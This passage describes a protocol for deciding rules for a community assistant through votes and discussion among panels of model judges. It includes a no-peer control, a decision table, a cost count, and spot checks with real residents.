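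5. The program repeats steps 3 and 4 as a no-peer control. Each judge writes as many messages under the same instructions, but sees only its own.
6. The assistant reports the first and second tallies side by side, with the control's result and the reasons.
7. If the two tallies give different verdicts, the assistant asks real residents.

Suppose the first vote is five to four for allowing such suggestions, with two groups in favour by two to one and the third against by two to one. After discussion, the first group votes two to one against, the second stays two to one in favour, and the third votes three to none against, so the total is six to three against. The right response depends partly on the control.

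| First vote (for–against) | After discussion | No-peer control | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–2 | 7–2 | 7–2 | Adopts the rule and records the two objections |
| 5–4 | 3–6 | 5–4 | Asks residents, and shows them the reasons that came up in discussion |
| 5–4 | 3–6 | 3–6 | Asks residents, and tells the designer that the judges drifted without any peers |

The second row matches the example. The exchange probably changed the votes, but that doesn't show whether the reasons were good. If someone pointed out that night workers can't wear earplugs, the residents can say at once whether that is true and whether it matters to them. In the third row, the designer should check the prompts, including whether they remind each judge of its first vote, since Jang and colleagues found that one such line could prevent nearly all changes of vote.

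The protocol takes 63 model calls: nine first votes, 18 discussion messages, nine second votes and 27 calls for the control. A single vote takes nine. The full protocol is too much for a decision about one message but reasonable for a rule that will govern dozens. A designer with many such rules to settle could run the control on only a sample of them.

All nine judges may share an error even when the tallies match. The assistant should therefore also ask residents about a random few of the questions on which the tallies agree. If residents overrule the panel as often on these questions as on the disputed ones, disagreement between the tallies is a poor guide to when the assistant needs to ask them.
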